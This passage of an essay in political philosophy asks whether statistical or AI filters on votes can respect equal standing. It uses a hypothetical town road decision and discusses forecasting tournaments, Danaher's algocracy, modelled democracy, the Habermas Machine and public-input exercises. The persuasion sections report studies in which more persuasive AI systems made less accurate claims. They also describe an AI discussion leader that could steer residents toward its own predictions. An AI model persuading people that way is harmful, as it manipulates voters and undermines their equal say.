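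People are fairly good judges of whether someone has repeated what they said, but not necessarily of whether an agent can say what they would think after a discussion. Participants who took part themselves changed their budgets by 15.4 percentage points on average, and those with an agent changed theirs by 13.9. Anthis and colleagues do not compare an agent's budget with the one the same person would have reached by discussing the same topic. Each participant also dealt with AI personas instead of other people, and nobody could say which budget was correct. So the study gives useful evidence about satisfaction and influence, but none about whether the agents made better decisions.

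### What a track record looks like

To justify a filter by its results, the organisers would need three things that neither study provides:

- They need a procedure-independent standard for the right answer.
- They need the filter's record against that standard, on questions that nobody used to build it.
- They need the record of a vote that counts everyone, on the same questions.

Forecasting tournaments come closest to meeting these conditions, because the correct answers eventually become known. In September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Hundreds of entrants predicted outcomes such as the price of Brent crude oil and whether a US state or EU country would restrict data centres. Those whose forecasts stayed closest to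 the truth for longest won the most points.

The cup's questions cover only about four months, and its human entrants are not necessarily the best in the world. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) calls such results closer to exhibition matches than strict contests, although its author works with one of the competing AI companies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* makes a stronger claim, since it compares the models with people who have outstanding forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this claim, saying that language models have not equalled the company's superforecasters in its work for clients. The company admits that the sample is small, and it has an obvious interest in the answer.

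Metaculus, which runs the cup, also runs a more careful comparison. In spring 2026, it hid the forecasts of ten professionals from the AI systems, or bots, and compared the two teams on 99 shared questions. The bots finished 1.25 points per question behind, compared with about 20 points a year earlier. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they were only 0.26 points behind in the summer round. Chance could easily account for either of the 2026 gaps. So AI systems can now forecast short-term events about as well as skilled people, and the town would be foolish to ignore them when estimating the number of lorries or the strength of a bridge.

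The tournament is also the clearest case of exclusion working. A team of the ten best bots was nearly level with the professionals in the summer, but a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind. In the spring round, Metaculus had chosen the best bots by their scores on one set of questions and then tested them on another, which is the right way to test a filter. When a group takes the median of its members' forecasts, including someone who has forecast badly for months can make the result less accurate. But Metaculus excluded bots because of their records, and the organisers have no records for the 30. The tournament would give the organisers no reason to drop a forecaster for failing to explain herself.

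### Questions without an answer key

The town can eventually check a forecast of lorry traffic but not a valuation of the wood, so no AI can build up a record of valuing woods correctly. An AI might predict exactly how much each road would shorten the drive to the hospital and how many trees it would destroy, but its recommendation would still depend on how many trees a minute saved is worth. It could take that figure from the residents, in which case it is counting their preferences, or supply its own, which no forecasting tournament has tested.

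Researchers could test an AI filter on questions of value, without assuming that any values are right, by asking it to predict what people will want after a weekend of discussion, then holding the discussion and asking them. Deliberative polls already survey people before and after, so the data exist. Accurate predictions would support the claim that the simulation's estimates match people's considered views. Ahlstrom-Vij might object that a weekend is too short to make anyone well informed, but a longer study could meet that objection. Even perfect predictions would not show that people's conclusions are good, because people might conclude something foolish after a poor briefing.

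### Predicting votes correctly and choosing the wrong road

Developers are more likely to test an AI delegate by how well it predicts a person's actual choices. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which language models predicted people's policy choices better than their political orientation did. Such tests can catch misrepresentation, but they cannot show that a filter improves decisions. Suppose a model correctly predicts the votes of all 40 silent residents, 30 for North and 10 for South. North wins by 55 to 45, as it would have without the model. The model can improve on the vote only where it departs from what people would have chosen, and every such departure counts as a mistake in a test of prediction.

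An imperfect model can also change the result without a good reason. Suppose it gets 80 per cent of the silent votes right, and 8 of the 40 wrong. If it has the same error rate for both sides' voters, it gives South 6 votes that belong to North, and North 2 that belong to South. North still wins, by 51 to 49. If all 8 mistakes favour South, South wins by 53 to 47. The model's accuracy about individuals is 80 per cent in both cases, so a developer who reported only that figure would leave out how the errors were split between the sides, which determines where the road goes.

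Mistakes in one direction are a particular danger with language models. A model trained on a lot of writing in praise of woods may tend to predict that anyone who has not explained her view would want to save one. It would then make the same prediction for all 40 residents.

### A hundred copies of one delegate

Errors of this kind do not cancel out as the group grows. Suppose the town lets 100 AI delegates decide whether the bridge is safe, and all of them are copies of a model that is right about such questions 80 per cent of the time. If the copies always agree, their majority is also right 80 per cent of the time. If 100 residents were each right only 60 per cent of the time but their mistakes were independent, their majority would be right about 97 per cent of the time.

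But residents talk to one another, so their mistakes are not independent either. If the correlation between any two voters' mistakes is *r*, then *n* voters are equivalent to roughly *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 100 residents are equivalent to about nine, and their majority is right only about three times in four, slightly less often than the copies. So the town can't assume that its residents would outperform a good model. It would have to measure how often each is right and how often they are wrong together, and testing a single delegate can't measure the second.

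Using models from several companies may help less than one would hope. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, asked four leading models from different companies to forecast all 104 matches of the tournament. The models picked the same most likely result in 92 per cent of matches, and none gave more accurate probabilities than the betting market. Some of this agreement is harmless, because good forecasters will often pick the same favourite, but a second or third model would rarely have changed the pick. The Metaculus results are a little more encouraging. In the spring, the best single bot finished 4.51 points behind the professionals and teams of two to ten bots finished about 2 points behind, though the differences were too noisy to show which team size was best.

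Discussion among the delegates may not make them more independent. Anthis and colleagues cite one experiment in which agents with opposing political positions drifted towards their model's leanings as they debated, and another in which groups of agents developed biases that no single agent had. If 100 delegates start with different opinions and end in agreement, they may only have returned to what the model would have said at the start, and an observer could wrongly conclude that a better argument had persuaded them.

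The town can use an accurate forecast without giving it any votes. The organisers could ask several AI systems with good records to estimate the traffic and accidents on each route, and could read out the estimates before the vote. Residents who all relied on the same bad estimate would make the same mistake, much as the delegates would. But a resident who had seen the bridge shake could say so, or vote against the forecast without explaining why.

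## Whether a statistical or AI filter can respect equal standing

Even if a model proved better than an ordinary vote at choosing roads, the 40 silent residents could still object that they never had an equal say, and the model's good record would not resolve that objection. Critics of automated decisions often put such objections in terms of legitimacy, although *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that they have mostly done so without engaging with political philosophers' work on the subject.

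### The threat of algocracy

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher starts from Estlund's political philosophy. He uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which computer algorithms structure and limit how people can take part. The officials may all be human. For example, a tax office is partly algocratic if software picks the people it audits, even if an inspector signs every letter.

Estlund worried about an argument that starts from the existence of right answers and ends with rule by the people who know them best. Danaher points out that the same reasoning can favour a machine. He then argues as follows:

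1. Legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.
3. Such reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

He bases the first premise partly on Estlund's requirement that a justification be acceptable to every qualified point of view. On his reading, people can accept a procedure in this sense only if its reasons are accessible and comprehensible to them. He leaves aside Estlund's worry about the hidden biases of an educated elite.

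Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each item on whatever shelf has room. The workers know this saves space, but they cannot find anything without the algorithm's help. Danaher thinks that when the state uses a system to coerce people, they should be able to examine the factors behind its results as well as know its general purpose. Companies and governments often keep those factors secret. Even programmers may find it hard to explain their own systems when those systems learn rules from data, and each new algorithm usually runs on top of many others.

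The first premise is too strong if it requires people to understand how each decision came about. Nobody can inspect the reasoning behind a secret ballot, and juries usually give no reasons. But voters can understand the rule that turns ballots into a result, and a regression can meet that standard fairly well. Ahlstrom-Vij's regression for the British referendum had 67 estimated parameters, which a government could print on one page. The argument is stronger against a large language model, because publishing its billions of parameters would not help people understand how it reaches a result.

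Danaher argues that algorithms threaten legitimacy, but he does not claim that every use of them is illegitimate. Algorithms may help catch more tax evaders, and a well-designed system might be less biased than the officials it replaces, so he thinks such gains have to be weighed against the loss of understanding.

He also considers keeping the algorithms and letting people challenge them. He cites a proposal by Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz to give people notice when an algorithm has targeted them, a hearing at which they can see the evidence and the logic, and review by an impartial adjudicator. He replies that some systems are too complex to review. For those that can be reviewed, citizens and judges would have to rely on experts to explain what the system had done, and few would feel able to contradict them. The experts would then hold the power, which would be a return to epistocracy.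 He thinks giving everyone a personal AI assistant would not help much either. When he wrote, teams of people and computers were playing the best chess, but the successful human partners tended to be those who deferred to the computer.

A resident can tell without an expert whether a language model has misreported her own preference, though he is right that she could not check the model itself without help.

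Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity makes a government illegitimate only through the resulting violations of people's rights and of obligations to them. For example, a man may be unable to contest a tax bill because nobody can tell him how the office calculated it. Volkov adds that algorithms do not seem to be bound by such obligations in the relevant sense. He concludes that the usual standards of legitimacy apply to them with less force, and that critics of algocracy need new arguments.

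His point about rights is persuasive, and it explains why secret jury discussions are tolerable, since the defendant has had a hearing and can appeal. His point about obligations does little to help the organisers. Even if a model owes nobody an explanation, the organisers chose it and will announce the result, so they still have to answer to the people whose preferences it excludes.

### What happens to a vote in modelled democracy

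If opacity matters because it violates people's rights, a transparent model could still be illegitimate because it denies people an equal say. Ahlstrom-Vij thinks modelled democracy, which estimates how people would vote if they were well informed, avoids this problem because it keeps the universal franchise. Brennan grants that his own plan to restrict the vote fails Estlund's requirement. He has also classed simulated voting as a form of epistocracy, but Ahlstrom-Vij calls that classification a mistake.

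Ahlstrom-Vij grants, for the sake of argument, that giving an interviewer one's opinions is not voting. But he regards voting as a means of making government follow people's preferences, and he thinks the model does that better than a ballot does. He also argues that correcting people's votes is not objectionably paternalistic, because a vote affects everyone else, unlike a decision not to wear a seat belt.

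These replies don't settle whether a person's stated preference still affects the result. The model includes an estimate for each person, so her background affects the result, but her stated preference does so only through its effect on the equation.

In the simplest version, the only thing the model includes about people is whether they passed the quiz. Suppose the 60 residents who gave reasons all pass and the 40 silent ones all fail. The model then estimates how the 40 would vote if they had passed, using only the votes of the 60. It gives everyone a 25 in 60 chance of preferring North, so North gets about 42 per cent, the same share it would get if the organisers threw out the 40 votes.

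If a model includes facts such as age and income, a group with many uninformed members keeps its full weight. But if the model estimates the effect of knowledge separately for each group, the preferences of the group's uninformed members still have no influence. They have some influence in the model Ahlstrom-Vij describes, because it uses everyone's answers to estimate how background is related to preference.

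A quiz with several possible scores can produce a stranger result. Suppose a district of 3,000 voters uses a two-question quiz and fits a logistic regression on the scores alone. In the last column, 100 people who got both questions wrong have switched from South to North:

| Questions right | Voters | Support for North at first | Support after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 60% | 70% |
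| 1 | 1,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 40% | 40% |
| North's actual votes | | 1,500 | 1,600 |
| North's modelled votes | | 1,200 | about 1,147 |

North has gained 100 supporters but lost about 53 modelled votes. The switch makes support for North look more closely tied to ignorance, so the model predicts a bigger shift towards South when it raises everyone's score. If the 100 new supporters had instead been people who got both questions right, North would have gained about 250 modelled votes.

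This breaks May's condition of positive responsiveness, under which a vote for North must never count against it. A person with a low score might help North more by telling the interviewer she prefers South. The example leaves out background facts, which would change the size of this effect and might reverse it for some voters, but nothing in the method prevents it.

Everyone takes part in modelled democracy, but people do not have equal influence, and some may have negative influence. A qualified resident can object to this without suspecting any hidden bias, so Ahlstrom-Vij's reply to worries about unknown factors does not answer her. He could say that influence matters only as a means to a government that follows informed preferences. But then the model is acceptable only to people who share that view of voting, and Christiano and Kolodny have reasonable grounds to reject it.

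### How the Habermas Machine works

A filter is easier to defend if people can reject what comes out of it. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, a system named after the philosopher, helps small groups find common ground. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it worked in the experiments that its makers published in 2024:

1. Each member of the group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and gives reasons.
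2. A language model drafts a number of statements, for example 32, that try to express what the members have in common.
3. Another model uses each member's written opinion to predict how she would rank the drafts.
4. The system runs a simulated election with these predicted rankings, using a voting rule such as the Schulze method, and shows the leading drafts to the group.
5. The members rank those drafts themselves and write critiques of the winner.
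6. The system uses the critiques to draft revised statements and selects among them in the same way. The members rank the revisions, then choose between the original winner and the best revision.

In these experiments, groups of up to five people spent about 15 minutes on each question. Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators. They approved of the revised statements more than the first ones, and groups ended up less divided. The first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones gave minorities extra weight.

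The summary of these results doesn't explain the extra weight. Perhaps members who already liked a statement had less to say about it, so most of the critiques came from people whose views it had left out. Giving the minority extra weight seems harmless or even desirable in a statement of common ground, but if the same text decided where to build a road, the minority would have more than an equal say. Tessler and colleagues say the system is not meant to make binding policy and that participants may reject its proposals. They also note that designers could change the rule for combining rankings to amplify minority voices on purpose. That would be a political decision, and someone other than the designers should probably make it.

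The main results measure endorsement, not correctness or equal standing. Tessler and colleagues say the original design deliberately did not consider whether people's opinions had any substance. If the group included the 15 residents who wrongly thought the northern bridge was weak, the machine might well draft a statement that everyone could accept but that still expressed concern about the bridge. Tessler and colleagues also warn that in large groups, a system that aims for endorsement may produce short, bland statements with little content.

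The simulated election raises a more direct question about equality because it removes most of the drafts before anyone sees them. If the model predicts some members' rankings badly, those members may never see the statement they would have liked best. Tessler and colleagues say this could happen to people who struggle to express their views or who write in non-standard English. This inequality is similar to the one Sanders and Young describe in meetings, but it is harder to notice because members do not know what the model predicted for them.

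Their January 2026 assessment suggests showing participants the predictions so that they can correct them, asking more questions when the model is unsure, and training it on a wider range of people. In the 2024 work, a fairly old and small model trained on participants' own rankings predicted better than a much larger general one. So the quality of the predictions depended heavily on whose rankings the developers had collected, and people over 65 were underrepresented.

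### Trusting a decision that nobody made

Ahlstrom-Vij expects people to accept modelled results because long interviews would make them feel heard, and cites research showing that people who feel heard are more willing to obey the law. An experiment by Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, shows why feeling heard is not enough to make a decision legitimate.

They studied "losers' consent", people's willingness to accept a decision that goes against them. Their 181 participants in the United States voted on three proposals about work, one of which was a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. About half had earlier given a 45-minute interview to an AI with a synthetic voice. About half, including some who had done the interview and some who had not, explored a chart that placed other people by their predicted support for the proposal. They could also click on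 a person to hear excerpts from that person's interview. After each vote, every participant learned that the decision had gone against their vote.

The chart increased people's trust in the outcomes by 0.71 standard deviations and their understanding of the decisions by 0.77. It also seemed to increase their willingness to comply by 0.34, though that result was less certain. It did not measurably change which policies they supported. People who had done the interview felt more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but the interview had no significant effect on most other measures.

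Fulay and colleagues invented the decision. They told each participant that their side had lost, and chose the profiles on that person's chart so that the crowd appeared to support the result. Supporters of the higher minimum wage saw a crowd that was mostly against it and were told that it had failed, while opponents saw a crowd that was mostly in favour and were told that it had passed. One participant rightly suspected that the percentages "were not real" but was reassured by hearing their own recording, since the recordings were genuine.

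This was a reasonable way to study how people react to losing. It also separates perceived legitimacy, people's belief that a decision is fair and deserves acceptance, from actual legitimacy, which depends on whether imposing the decision is permissible. The chart raised perceived legitimacy even though there was no collective decision that could have been legitimate. Similarly, an interview can make a person feel heard even if nothing she said could have affected the result.

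Perceptions still matter, because a town will find it hard to govern people who think it cheats them. But organisers can defend a filter by showing that residents trust it only if those residents would have noticed a rigged count. Some of the participants Fulay and colleagues interviewed afterwards asked for things that would help people notice, such as vote tallies, a record of who voted which way and a chance to vote again. One also said "That's not a reason" when complaining that majority support was the only explanation offered.

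### How AI companies screen public input

Two AI companies have asked the public how their systems should behave, and both had to decide how to use the answers. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot. Participants wrote short statements on Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

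The researchers chose the criteria for filtering the content that participants supplied. They removed statements they considered hateful, nonsensical, irrelevant, repetitive or technically infeasible. They gave priority to statements supported across different opinion groups, then merged similar ones and rewrote them in a form suitable for training the model.

OpenAI published a similar exercise, *Collective alignment*, in August 2025. More than 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions and explained their rankings. The company compared these rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and drafted possible changes where the two differed. It adopted some of these changes but not others, so here, too, the company decided which public views would change the document.

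Neither exercise deprived anyone of a vote they were entitled to, since the companies were consulting people about the companies' own products. Removing a statement is also milder than excluding a person, because its author can still vote on the other statements. But deciding that a statement is "irrelevant" or "technically infeasible", or that two statements mean the same thing, takes judgement. In the town, an organiser might merge "save the wood" and "protect the southern fields" into "protect nature". Almost everyone could support the merged statement, but the wood is on the northern route, so merging would hide the disagreement the vote was meant to settle.

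### Reasons that anyone can generate

The organisers' original rule excludes people who give no reason, but any resident can now ask a chatbot for a good reason to prefer North and paste the answer into the form.

Suppose half the residents have thought carefully about the road. Without chatbots, 90 per cent of the careful residents and 30 per cent of the others give a reason, so a resident who gives one has a 75 per cent chance of being careful. With chatbots, the figures might be 98 and 90 per cent. A resident who gives a reason then has a 52 per cent chance of being careful, barely above the starting 50 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the organisers will learn less from stated reasons whenever chatbots help careless people more than careful ones.

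Officials may not be able to tell messages written by people from those written by a machine. Before ChatGPT existed, Kreps and Kriner sent thousands of emails to more than 7,000 American state legislators, some written by students and others by an earlier language model. They report in *The Potential Impact of Emerging Technologies on Democratic Representation* (2023) that response rates to the two kinds of email differed by less than two percentage points. Legislators may answer letters they suspect a machine wrote, so this is only indirect evidence that they were fooled.

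Chatbots also weaken Sanders and Young's objection that demanding reasons favours practised speakers, since an AI coach could help people put their views into words, as Tessler and colleagues suggest. If every resident had such a coach, the rule would unfairly exclude fewer people, but satisfying it would be weaker evidence of careful thought. The people still excluded might be those who dislike chatbots or think they should not have to explain themselves.

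A chatbot's reason can still be useful to the neighbours, just as a reason that someone invents after choosing can be. So the town has as much cause as before to discuss reasons, but less cause to use them to decide which preferences count.

The help may also change what people think. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Those who used a writing assistant set up to favour one side were more likely to argue for that side, and their answers to a later survey also moved towards it. A silent resident who asks for help only to satisfy the organisers could come away with a different preference.

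### When the filter changes the preferences

An AI that talks to people before it estimates their preferences might persuade them more effectively than any neighbour. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

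Revision depends on people changing their minds, and an AI may persuade a resident by telling her something true about the bridge. But *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), an earlier study of nearly 77,000 people in Britain, found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. If residents change their minds after talking to such a system, the organisers cannot assume that the residents heard better reasons.

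Persuasion can also spoil a test of how well a model predicts people's views after a discussion. Suppose a model predicts that 25 of the 40 silent residents will choose South, then leads the discussion, and 25 do choose South. The prediction would be correct whether the model had accurately estimated the residents' views or had talked 15 of them out of supporting North.

The organisers could guard against this by having someone else lead the discussion. They could also randomly assign residents to groups with and without the AI and compare how much their opinions changed. A test with 40 people would detect only a large effect, so the developer would have to run it on many more people before the town used the system.

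Equal standing is at risk even if the AI argues honestly. If one company's system talks privately to all 100 residents, whoever writes its instructions has an influence that no resident can match. Each resident still has one vote, but the discussion no longer takes place among equals. At a meeting, by contrast, the other residents can at least hear a persuasive speaker and answer her.

### What the 30 could demand

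These objections suggest five conditions for any filter that affects votes:

- The organisers publish the criteria before the vote, in terms that residents can follow. All 100 residents have an equal vote on adopting the filter and, later, on keeping it.
- Each person receives notice of what the filter did to her preference while there is still time to change it.
- She has a chance to answer, by correcting a mistake or explaining what the filter missed.
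- She can appeal to people who neither designed the filter nor run it.
- She has the final say on what her own preference is and whether it counts.

Estlund's requirement makes public criteria necessary, since nobody can accept or reject a justification she has never seen. Crawford and Schultz proposed something close to notice, a chance to answer, and appeal. Fulay and colleagues built small versions of two of these into their chart, which showed each user her predicted position and let her dispute it.

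If residents don't have the final say, a filter could meet all the other conditions and still take away a resident's vote. She could be notified politely, attend a hearing and lose her appeal. That is acceptable in a criminal trial, because whether the defendant committed the offence is not his to decide, but a resident does have the authority to decide which road she votes for. Her preference may be foolish, but the vote is held because residents disagree about which preferences are foolish.

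The final say also answers part of Danaher's worry about experts. A resident can say that a language model has recorded her preference wrongly without understanding how it works, and no expert can overrule her. Experts would still have to check the system for errors that affect everyone. The town could draw a panel of residents by lot to hear appeals about other matters, such as whether two statements mean the same thing.

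The organisers could still reject forged or duplicate ballots, since those cases concern whose vote it is, not whether the vote is a good one. They could also protect people from malicious preferences through rights, which Goodin calls output filters.

Excluding a person's vote cannot satisfy these conditions unless that person agrees. If the 40 silent residents all ask for their votes back, North wins by 55 to 45. Excluding arguments is easier to justify. The organisers can leave the false claim about the bridge out of the briefing, tell the residents who made it, and let them appeal. Those residents can still vote as they like.

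Revision gives each person the final say through her ballot, so most of the conditions apply to the discussion. If an AI takes part, residents should be able to see its instructions, know who wrote them, and talk without it. The ballot should be private so that neither the AI nor the neighbours can press anyone to change it.

Simulation can satisfy the conditions if the estimate is only a proposal, but much then depends on how non-replies are treated. The model that wrongly predicts 8 of the 40 silent votes, all in South's favour, gives South a win by 53 to 47. North would win only if at least four of those eight residents corrected their entries. If they did so only as often as Habermolt's users revised their agents' opinions, fewer than one of the eight would respond on average, though people with a real mistake to correct might respond more often. An estimate should therefore replace a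 resident's vote only if she confirms it, and her original vote should stand if she does not reply.

This rule would turn modelled democracy into a source of advice. The government could give each voter the model's estimate of how a well-informed person like her would vote, and she could adopt it or ignore it. Ahlstrom-Vij could fairly object that the least informed voters might be the least likely to adopt it, so the votes counted would still reflect the ignorance he wants to correct. How much a country would lose depends on how much better the estimates are than the votes they would replace, which nobody has yet measured.
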